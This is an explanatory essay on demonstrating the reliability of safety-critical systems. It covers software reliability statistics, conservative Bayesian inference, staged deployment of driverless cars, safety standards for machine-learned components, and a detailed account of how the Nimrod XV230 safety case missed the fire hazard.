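Programs usually get more reliable as testers remove faults, and statistical models can predict the trend. But the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and most of the models don't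 account for this.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment with six programs, generously assuming that each correction would keep reducing the failure rate by the same proportion. They estimated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that had to be corrected for a program to meet the one-in-a-billion target.

In one form of redundancy, separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a system failure within an hour could be up to about 1%.

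The evidence is against the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's version fail is more likely to make another's fail. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton's later analysis of the same experiment, which found that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version. This is a useful improvement, but much smaller than independent failures would give. Measuring how often versions fail together would take testers as many hours as testing the whole system directly.

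Suppose a development method has produced n systems and every one has met its target. For an observer with no earlier opinion, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes this is 11 in 12, so there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will miss its target. Even this figure is optimistic, because confirming that ten systems met a target of 10⁻⁹ would take an enormous amount of operation.

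A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, if the proof contains no mistake. But the proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

A good development method and a long test without failures justify more confidence together than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the improvement is modest. For the strictest targets, the reliability an assessor can justify claiming still falls short by several orders of magnitude. They concluded that a developer might well build a system that meets those targets but would not know it until the system had been used a great deal. They therefore recommended designing plants and vehicles so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable.

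Some readers turned this into a fixed rule that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never said so. Their earlier paper did mention a British nuclear guideline with a limit of 10⁻⁴, which may be where the number came from. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and it changes with technology, as it already had with faster computers. A claim of 10⁻⁴ per demand needs 30,000 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, and a computer that simulates one demand a minute can run these in three weeks. The doubt is then about the simulator and whether the program that checks the answers is right.

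Targets had also become stricter, from a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor to 10⁻⁹ for that of a proposed new reactor. Nobody was systematically recording how well the recommended practices worked, or how often a property that someone had "proved" turned out to be false. Some practitioners had concluded that numbers are useless for software. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, arguing that choosing between two sets of practices requires a judgement about probabilities, because it means judging which will lead to fewer accidents. It seems to me that any decision to put a system into service requires such a judgement, even if nobody writes the number down.

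### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone cannot support a claim, the argument must also rely on the assessor's earlier beliefs. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor describes those beliefs as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. But nobody has a detailed opinion about every possible rate. Choosing a convenient curve for the prior therefore adds assumptions that the assessor cannot defend, and these can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

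Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a few beliefs. Its result is the lowest confidence given by any prior compatible with them.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Their assessor holds one main belief, that with probability θ the car's rate of fatal accidents per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The claim is that the rate is below some less demanding limit p. After n miles without a fatality, the worst case is a car that either only just meets the goal or only just misses the limit. Confidence in the claim is then

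θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the limit is the rate for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a hundredth of that rate. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million. The formula for a clean record, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 275 million. The assessor therefore needs a good reason to start at 90%, such as a simple safety system that can stop the car and that engineers have verified by conventional means. No number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates.

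### When the system or its setting changes

After a system or its setting changes, assessors tend to either accept the whole of its old record or discard it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). Conservative Bayesian inference can give the record partial weight, through an assumption called "no worse than the existing system". The assessor states a probability, φ, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, or that the same system is at least as safe in its new setting.

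Zhao and colleagues work out what this is worth. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which was just enough for the claim above. The new version needs the following mileage to support the same claim:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

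One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. The last row requires more than the 69 million miles the old version needed starting from nothing, because the assessor began with a stronger belief about the old version. The assessor believed that the old version was probably a hundred times safer than a human driver, but has said only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

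Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles by the old version increase the failure-free mileage that the new version needs. This happens because the assessor allows some probability that the new version is worse than the old one. In the worst case, the old version was almost perfect and the new one falls just short of the limit. An extremely long failure-free record makes this case more credible, because an almost perfect old version would produce such a record.

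In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published a smaller example in which the car stays the same and the season changes. The car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count driving scenarios instead of miles, and the claim is that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor is 80% sure that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

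With these numbers, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving helped less and less, and the confidence levelled off at a value that depended on both the record and the assessor's beliefs. The published confidences are slightly higher than the stated beliefs seem to allow, so the 120 is best treated as a rough figure.

The result assumes that the car did not fail in either season, that scenarios are independent, and that the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The example therefore concerns a system with its own record in a new setting, which is an easier case than a successor relying on its predecessor's record. Even in this easier case, the 90% is a judgement. Summer's smaller share of difficult scenarios makes it plausible that summer is no worse, but it does not justify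 90% specifically, and the car could still have a fault that only low summer sun triggers.

For a new version, φ is harder to justify. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and asked whether building an automatic landing system should count as similar to building a fly-by-wire system. A developer could look instead at how earlier updates turned out, but by their formula for good practice, an observer with no other information would need to see 98 similar updates in a row prove no worse before being 99% sure that the next would be no worse. Each of those updates would also need enough operating experience to show that it was no worse.

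## What do engineers rely on when the technology is new?

The makers of a new system have to persuade a regulator or customer that it is safe before it has been used in service. They can offer evidence of a disciplined development process, analysis of the design, tests in simulated service, and a design that stays safe even if the new part fails. Each provides some of the evidence that a long service record would have provided.

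### A disciplined development process

IEC 61508 and DO-178C set out how developers should work, on the theory that careful work leaves fewer faults. Both require more care where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508 grades software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), and highly recommends formal methods, which describe a program mathematically, only at SIL 4, the highest level. Under DO-178C, software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 if the effects would be minor.

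Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that Western aviation regulators accept compliance with DO-178C as sufficient evidence about design faults in software. The regulators do not ask for a statistical demonstration that the software meets the target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour.

Engineers have not agreed on what failure rate a given development process supports. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what they could claim for a system on the grounds that its developers had followed the practices for a particular safety integrity level. Expensive, heavily verified projects have produced some very unreliable software. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start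 properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that process evidence, such as reviews and proofs, is better used to assess the probability that software has no dangerous fault, because these practices aim to remove faults altogether. They provide little evidence about whether faulty software would fail once in a thousand hours or once in a million. Linking practices directly to failure rates in a standard confuses how reliable a system is with how sure anyone can be of its reliability.

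A small doubt can outweigh a strong safety claim. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a system has a one in ten million chance of a mishap per mission, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, almost all of it due to the doubt. Strigini proposes adding a backup claim that holds even if the main one is wrong. If the assessor could show that the chance of a mishap is at most one in 10,000 in any case, the overall figure would fall to about one in 100,000.

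### Analysis and proof

Engineers can also work out how a design will behave by calculating stresses, tracing the effects of each component's failure, and sometimes proving properties of a program. A proof covers every input, including those no tester would think to try. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests.

A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification is safe. If the specification requires a reactor's temperature sensor to discard fast-rising readings, a proof will confirm that it does, and the sensor will still fail to detect a runaway reaction.

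In aviation, the danger does seem to lie in how requirements are set. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements, even though the verification methods are fairly elementary, mainly code reviews, static analysis (automated checks of the code without running it) and testing. The failures have come from requirements that did not cover every hazard, or from earlier mistakes in describing the system's surroundings.

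Aviation's record suggests that its development process works better than anyone can prove in advance. That is less reassuring for a new technology, because its hazards are harder to list. Safety measures can also introduce new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay must then consider what happens if that system fails. They repeat the analysis until they find no new hazards, but the list may still be incomplete.

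### Tests in simulated service

Testers can draw simulated conditions at random, in the proportions they expect in service, and use the results to estimate a failure rate. Or they can concentrate on difficult cases, which usually reveals faults sooner but doesn't directly give a rate. IEC 61508 provides for the random method, called statistical testing, and British nuclear regulators expect it for important software.

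An example of the second kind comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

These results are good evidence that the software avoids mistakes that kill people today, but weak evidence about mistakes that only a computer would make, because the set included no crashes caused by such mistakes. A simulator has a similar weakness, even when testers choose the inputs at random, because its builders decide which conditions it can produce and will leave out the ones they have not thought of.

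Engineers test a part at a higher temperature or load than it will meet in service to learn in months how it will age over decades. They have to assume that the harsher conditions speed up the same decay that will occur in service. Past use supports that assumption for a familiar metal, but a new material may decay in a way that the test does not speed up.

### Conservative design

Engineers can also rely less on the new part. They can add a margin by making the part stronger than it should ever need to be. US rules for airliners generally require a structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Nuclear engineers choose "design basis events", the worst credible events that a plant must survive, such as the largest credible tsunami.

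A safety margin helps only with the quantity it covers, and only if engineers have estimated that quantity roughly correctly. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 was far higher than its designers had allowed for. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses Fukushima as an example of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong.

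Redundancy means having a second component that can take over from the first. It works well against random failures but not against design faults, which identical copies share. A backup of a different design helps, though Bloomfield and Rushby think it is very difficult to estimate how much.

The most useful option for a new technology is often a guard, a simple and separate system that monitors the new part and intervenes when something goes wrong. This works when checking a result is easier than producing it. A guard may need only a few measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a nuclear protection system can assess the state of the core from temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of what is happening inside.

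*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes safeguards for an aircraft that steers itself as it taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. If the network or the controller malfunctions, monitoring should detect it and a backup should take over. If the aircraft still strays too far from the centreline, emergency braking should stop it before it leaves the runway.

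The safety argument can then rest mainly on the guards, which engineers can verify by conventional means. But the argument depends on the guards staying unchanged. Denney and Pai warn of "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. For example, an airport might let aircraft stray a little further from the centreline before the backup takes over, so that they clear the runway sooner. If nothing bad happens, the change looks harmless and the operators may relax something else, so the risk can grow even though the record stays clean.

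Guards are also harder to design for a complicated setting. A fixed obstacle is fairly easy to detect, but danger in city traffic can be subtle, and braking may not be the right response. Engineers can measure how good a guard is only in relation to the system it protects. A guard might catch 99% of the dangerous errors made by one version of a neural network, but the next version may make fewer errors overall and more of the kind that the guard misses.

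It can even be hard to tell whether a guard was right to step in. Salako and Muhammad note that if a car brakes and no accident follows, this does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened if the car had not braked, usually in a simulation, which may be wrong.

### How regulators combine them

When a "novel or unusual" design feature makes the existing aviation rules inadequate or inappropriate, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes "special conditions" under section 21.16 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. These are extra rules for that product, and they must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The manufacturer then shows by analysis and testing that the design complies.

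Special conditions set requirements but don't supply evidence. They also cover only the hazards that the FAA and the manufacturer recognise when they write them. The conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries had this limitation. Special conditions are useful because they apply to a technology in a particular product. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the FAA certifies only whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because the same software can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

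Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has principles for equipment that no established code covers. Under them, the designer should start from the codes for similar equipment whose failure would matter about as much. If there are none, the designer should use experience, tests, analysis or a combination of these to show that the equipment will do its job as reliably as its role requires.

For software, the nuclear regulator expects an argument with two "legs". The first is production excellence, which means that the developers followed good practice and tested their work thoroughly. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the development team examine the finished product, partly through statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider this approach more realistic than aviation's. They add that a nuclear plant has several different layers of protection,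 so the individual systems assessed this way have usually not had extreme targets.

The two legs make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A careful process can still produce a bad program, and testing the finished program may reveal this. But if both teams work from the same list of hazards, both can miss the same hazard.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment, has a procedure for qualifying new technology, called DNV-RP-A203. The developer first states what the technology must do and in what conditions, and then breaks it down into parts and grades the novelty of each. The grade depends on both the technology and its application:

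| Application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A part in category 1 brings no new technical uncertainties, so ordinary methods are enough. For parts in the other categories, the developer works out how each could fail, plans and carries out analyses and tests to address those failures, and judges whether the results meet the original requirements. If they don't, the developer changes the design or the requirements and tries again.

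This table gives a proven sensor in an entirely new kind of reactor the same grade as an unproven sensor in a familiar one. This is sensible, because records often mislead people about a new operating profile. But the grading depends on someone noticing that the application is new, just as a proven-in-use claim does.

### Starting small

Some doubt remains after all this work, so developers commonly start on a small scale. Makers of driverless cars do this, and some AI developers release new models in stages. Some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, it justifies a little more. Bishop and colleagues, who call this process "confidence bootstrapping", calculate how much more.

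Their method does not try to establish a failure rate. It gives the probability that a system will get through a stated further period without a mishap. The assessor supplies one belief, the probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. Suppose that the system has run for some time without a mishap and will now run for k times as long. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that the fault would have stayed hidden so far. The chance of a mishap in the coming period is then

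(1 − P) × x × (1 − xᵏ) ÷ [P + (1 − P) × x].

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the highest chance of a mishap. If an assessor is 92% sure that there is no fault, and the coming period is five times as long as the record, that value is about 0.7 and the chance of a mishap is just under 5%. A more frequent fault would probably have shown up already, and a rarer one would be less likely to cause a mishap in the coming period.

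The table shows how sure the assessor must be at the outset that there is no fault:

| Length of the coming period | For 90% confidence in no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the record | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal to the record | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times the record | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times the record | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, the assessor must start almost as confident as the result requires, so the record adds practically nothing. The record helps a great deal over shorter periods. Someone who gives even odds that a system has no fault can be 95% confident that it will run without failure for another fifth of the time it has already run.

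The calculation counts the fleet's total operation, so a growing fleet uses up the period it covers quickly. Suppose a mine tests five self-driving trucks for two years without a mishap, and the assessor has the same 92% belief as in the earlier example. The assessor can then be 95% confident of 600 more truck-months without a mishap. Five trucks would take ten years to operate for that long, but if ten more trucks enter service every month, the fleet will do so in only about ten months. If the mine instead adds three trucks a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period stays above 15 months throughout. Regulators can use this calculation to decide how fast a fleet may grow.

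Much depends on the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to have no dangerous faults. That is the right basis, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that hardly anyone collects the data. The first stage also has no operating record, so the people it exposes to risk depend entirely on the evidence from before operation.

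The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a truck in a mine, but not for cars on public roads, whose makers update them often. A small test fleet also cannot sample all the places where a larger one will drive. A single mishap destroys the confidence the method has built up. That is reasonable in the first months, but any large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and assessors then need other methods.

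### Driverless taxis

California builds these stages into its permits. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy them. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit for the first stage, six have received one for the second, and three have received one to deploy cars without a human driver. A company can also return to an earlier stage, as Cruise did when it lost its permits to deploy and to test without a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for carrying passengers, which differ for free pilot rides and paid service (CPUC, 2026).

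Waymo's cars have driven the furthest without a human driver, covering 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. According to the company's own analysis of crash reports required by federal regulators, they were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes that caused any injury were 82% less frequent. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and researchers can check the analysis because Waymo publishes its data.

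Waymo now has a substantial record of its own, but the company says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Even with no deaths, its mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The analysis combines many versions of the software and covers cities with hardly any snow. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

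The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had too few miles to analyse. California banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Highway 101 incidents, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. It then issued two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz,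 2026).

The ban is consistent with the figures for city streets, because a good record there was not enough for freeways, where a construction closure presents different problems at much higher speeds. Staged deployment also let the regulator act on precursors before anyone was hurt. The state's updated regulations set stricter safety-readiness criteria for permits and expand data reporting, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

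Correcting a fault may not solve the problem. In 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had failed to stop for school buses. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that federal investigators were asking in November 2026 whether the correction had worked. Bishop and colleagues had warned that, with machine learning, repeated corrections may make the failure rate go up and down without any lasting improvement.

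### Machine-learned components

A machine-learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, so there is usually no detailed specification to check it against, and engineers cannot fully explain how it works. This weakens both analysis and the usual evidence from the development process. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers must rely on testing from the outside, which gives very low confidence, and therefore need guards or independent backups.

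Older standards mostly kept AI components out of safety systems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, and IEC 61511 excludes AI from the controllers that plants select for SIL 2 on the basis of prior use. Newer documents accept machine learning under certain conditions.

Cars have the most developed set of safety standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers shortcomings in systems that work as designed, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI, and Salako and Muhammad describe it as guidance for building convincing safety arguments about AI-based systems in vehicles. An American standard, UL 4600, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover and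 calls for the case's owners to update it as they learn from operation.

For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing functional-safety standards to the first. The second needs additional methods, which developers can identify. No adequate methods are known for the third. The report also considers how a system uses the AI, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on safety. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and the IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements.

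None of these documents gives a method for deriving a failure rate from how a component was trained, so engineers still need evidence from operation. One way to collect it safely is "shadow mode", in which the component receives real inputs but controls nothing, and engineers compare its outputs with what happened. They can find many of its errors this way, but they cannot see how other drivers would have reacted to its decisions.

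Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, warn against reducing such data to a single failure rate, because a vision system that works well on clear days may do much worse in heavy rain. They keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weight the estimates by how often each combination occurs. Applying this to a system that detects people in road scenes, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that the overall rate had hidden. Engineers still have to choose which conditions to separate, and a component may fail in a condition they did not think to record.

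## How did the Nimrod safety case miss the fire hazard?

Unlike a new system, the Nimrod had a long record of use. XV230, the aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan, had entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in October 1969, the first of its type to do so. The fleet's safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, listed hot-air ducts running beside fuel pipes as a hazard, but the team responsible for the fleet rated the risk as tolerable. The fullest account of how this happened is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave.

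### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230 took on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker in flight. About 90 seconds later, the crew received fire and smoke warnings almost simultaneously, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary*. Smoke entered the cabin, the aircraft lost pressure, and the crew turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warnings, the pilot of a nearby Harrier reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave later recalled that the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

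Fighting kept the RAF's Board of Inquiry away from the crash site, and most of the wreckage soon disappeared. The Board had the data recorder, part of a mission tape and witness accounts. It concluded that towards the end of refuelling, fuel either overflowed from the main tank or leaked from a coupling. The fuel then probably reached a hot-air duct through a gap between two types of insulation.

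This is a reconstruction, but the British and American air accident investigators who reviewed it agreed with its main conclusions. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow, and he was sure it ignited in the starboard "No. 7 tank dry bay", a compartment beside a fuel tank.

### Three changes in twenty years

The original manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the Nimrod's cross-feed duct in about 1969. It carried hot air from a running engine to start a stopped one, so crews could shut down engines on patrol and restart them later. JPT's *Risk management* explains that the duct passed through the bottom of the dry bay, where leaking fuel could pool, and close to a tangle of fuel pipes.

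In about 1979, British Aerospace added a cooling system called the Supplementary Conditioning Pack, which took hot air from the same duct. A contributor to the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* points out that the duct had to be full of hot air whenever the pack was running. This greatly extended the time when a leak could meet a hot surface.

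The last change came in about 1989, when British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. The RAF had first added such equipment in 1982 for the Falklands War, according to SPE, which publishes JPT. Refuelling gave fuel another way to escape when the duct might well be hot.

The duct was a fire hazard from the beginning, and each later change made it worse in a way that was easy to miss. The new cooling pack contained no fuel and the refuelling equipment contained nothing hot enough to ignite fuel, so an engineer who examined only one of them could overlook the danger. Under European railway law, companies must consider small changes together, but only recent ones, and the Nimrod changes were about ten years apart.

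### Who wrote the safety case, and who checked it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

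According to the review's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". For many of them it only recommended further work. The two groups overlapped, so together they made up less than 70% of the hazards. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups.

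At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the other two organisations the impression that its work was complete. The review found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. Both organisations could have found the number in the reports, but the project team had delegated the job to a relatively junior person and did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

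The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable".

The team was under pressure. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, Haddon-Cave describes a defence logistics organisation that had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while supporting wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 1998, an RAF review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as ever with far fewer people, and that the fleet's airworthiness needed close attention from managers. Notes of a meeting about its report describe the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of the team's leaders but did not excuse them.

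### How H73 came to be "Tolerable"

A risk rating combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. A fire beside a fuel tank could destroy the aircraft, so H73 could be tolerable only if such a fire was very unlikely.

George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest into the deaths that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread. Army Technology reports that he admitted the grade should have been higher, which would have led to further action. The Board of Inquiry had already called the grading "overly optimistic", according to FlightGlobal.

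Estimating the likelihood properly would have required data on how often fuel leaked, ducts failed and the duct was hot. AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, recommends using several sources, including maintenance data, surveys of the aircraft's condition and what staff remember. The Nimrod's managers had this kind of information, but according to the review, they did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. The "Improbable" rating was therefore closer to an opinion than a measurement, and Haddon-Cave judged the team's basis for rating the outstanding risks "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

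A factual mistake may also have contributed. In 2007, CLA wrote in *Nimrod Information*, another thread on the pilots' forum, that the person who drafted the safety case had noticed the danger of fuel beside hot air but believed that the pipes were cold in flight. If so, a low grade would have seemed reasonable, because fuel can drip onto a cold pipe for years without catching fire.

An anonymous post is weak evidence, but it fits the review's finding that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped write the safety case. Any Nimrod air engineer would have known when the duct was in use. A second contributor to the thread, who wrote as a member of the Nimrod force, said that air engineers did not know the safety case existed. This contributor also believed that the air engineer on the Board of Inquiry was the first aircrew member to read it and the one who found the errors, but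 had not checked this with the engineer.

The RAF could have reduced the risk quickly. The same contributor said that from 3 September 2006, the day after the accident, crews had to keep the cross-feed duct closed once they had started the engines on the ground. They could no longer use it to restart an engine in flight, so they stopped shutting engines down except in an emergency. This was a real drawback on long patrols, but if H73 had been given a higher grade, someone would have had to weigh that drawback against the risk of fire.

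### What thirty years of flying covered

The review attributes much of the carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork. Their reasoning had some merit, since a fault that caused a fire on one flight in a thousand would have been discovered long before 2004. But the fleet's record meets none of the conditions that the standards place on past use.

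The design had changed during the aircraft's service. When BAE Systems finished its work in 2004, the duct had been in service for about 35 years, but the cooling pack for only about 25 and the permanent refuelling equipment for about 15. Flights before 1982 provide no evidence about refuelling in the air. Most later flights may provide none either, because this kind of fuel overflow can happen only when an aircraft takes on fuel from a tanker. The relevant measure of exposure was the number of refuellings with the duct hot, which cannot be worked out from total years or flying hours.

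The RAF had also changed how it used the aircraft. From the late 1990s it flew Nimrods heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and these long missions probably required more refuelling.

The formula for failure-free use assumes a constant failure rate, but the aircraft were getting older, and seals harden and metal corrodes with age. The Board's report, quoted in *Nimrod Information*, describes gaps in the duct insulation on other Nimrods. In a test of one damaged section, the insulation's surface was only 16 degrees cooler than the bare metal, in a system that carried air at about 400°C. XV230 would probably have retired before September 2006 if its replacement had not been late.

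Finally, the record of leaks was incomplete. In a March 2006 report quoted in the same thread, QinetiQ noted that tests at Kinloss could not find some of the leaks that crews had reported on operations abroad, and it could not establish what was done about them. In November 2007 another Nimrod leaked fuel while refuelling, and FlightGlobal quotes the head of the RAF, Glenn Torpy, as saying that engineers had not yet been able to reproduce the leak on the ground.

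The leaks were the most useful part of the record, and they were evidence of a hazard despite the lack of fires. Suppose that one in every 100 leaks near the duct starts a fire. A fleet that had 50 such leaks would still have a 60% chance of never having had a fire. Someone who counted only fires would miss those 50 chances for one to start. These figures are invented, since nobody was tracking the real ones.

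Haddon-Cave says the leaks of the 1970s and 1980s "did not ring alarm bells". He calls this "the normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a warning sign because nothing terrible has followed it. Aerossurance explains that poor experience in service can even become an argument that the system is robust. Each leak without a fire made the Nimrod look more tolerant of leaks, although the leak may have been harmless only because it missed the hot part of the duct.

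### The burst duct on XV227

On 22 November 2004, three months after the August meeting, a post-flight check of another Nimrod, XV227, found that a cooling-pack duct had failed. A unit inquiry blamed corrosion, which had pitted and cracked the metal, and recommended replacing that duct throughout the fleet as soon as possible. Da4orce reposted a minister's answer to Parliament about the incident in *Nimrod Information*.

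In *Nimrod Information*, Tappers Dad posted an extract from the incident report with two findings directly relevant to H73. The first was that neither the burst duct nor the section of the cross-feed duct in the bomb bay had a system to warn of escaping hot air. The second was that all operators of ageing aircraft should expect failures in places that nobody had inspected before.

The duct on XV227 burst, whereas in the later accident to XV230 fuel probably overflowed onto an intact duct. Haddon-Cave considered whether a failed duct on XV230 might have damaged a fuel coupling and caused a leak, but he thought this much less likely than an overflow or an ordinary leak. The XV227 incident was still a precursor, because it showed that part of the hot-air system was in worse condition than anyone had realised and that a crew might get no warning when it failed.

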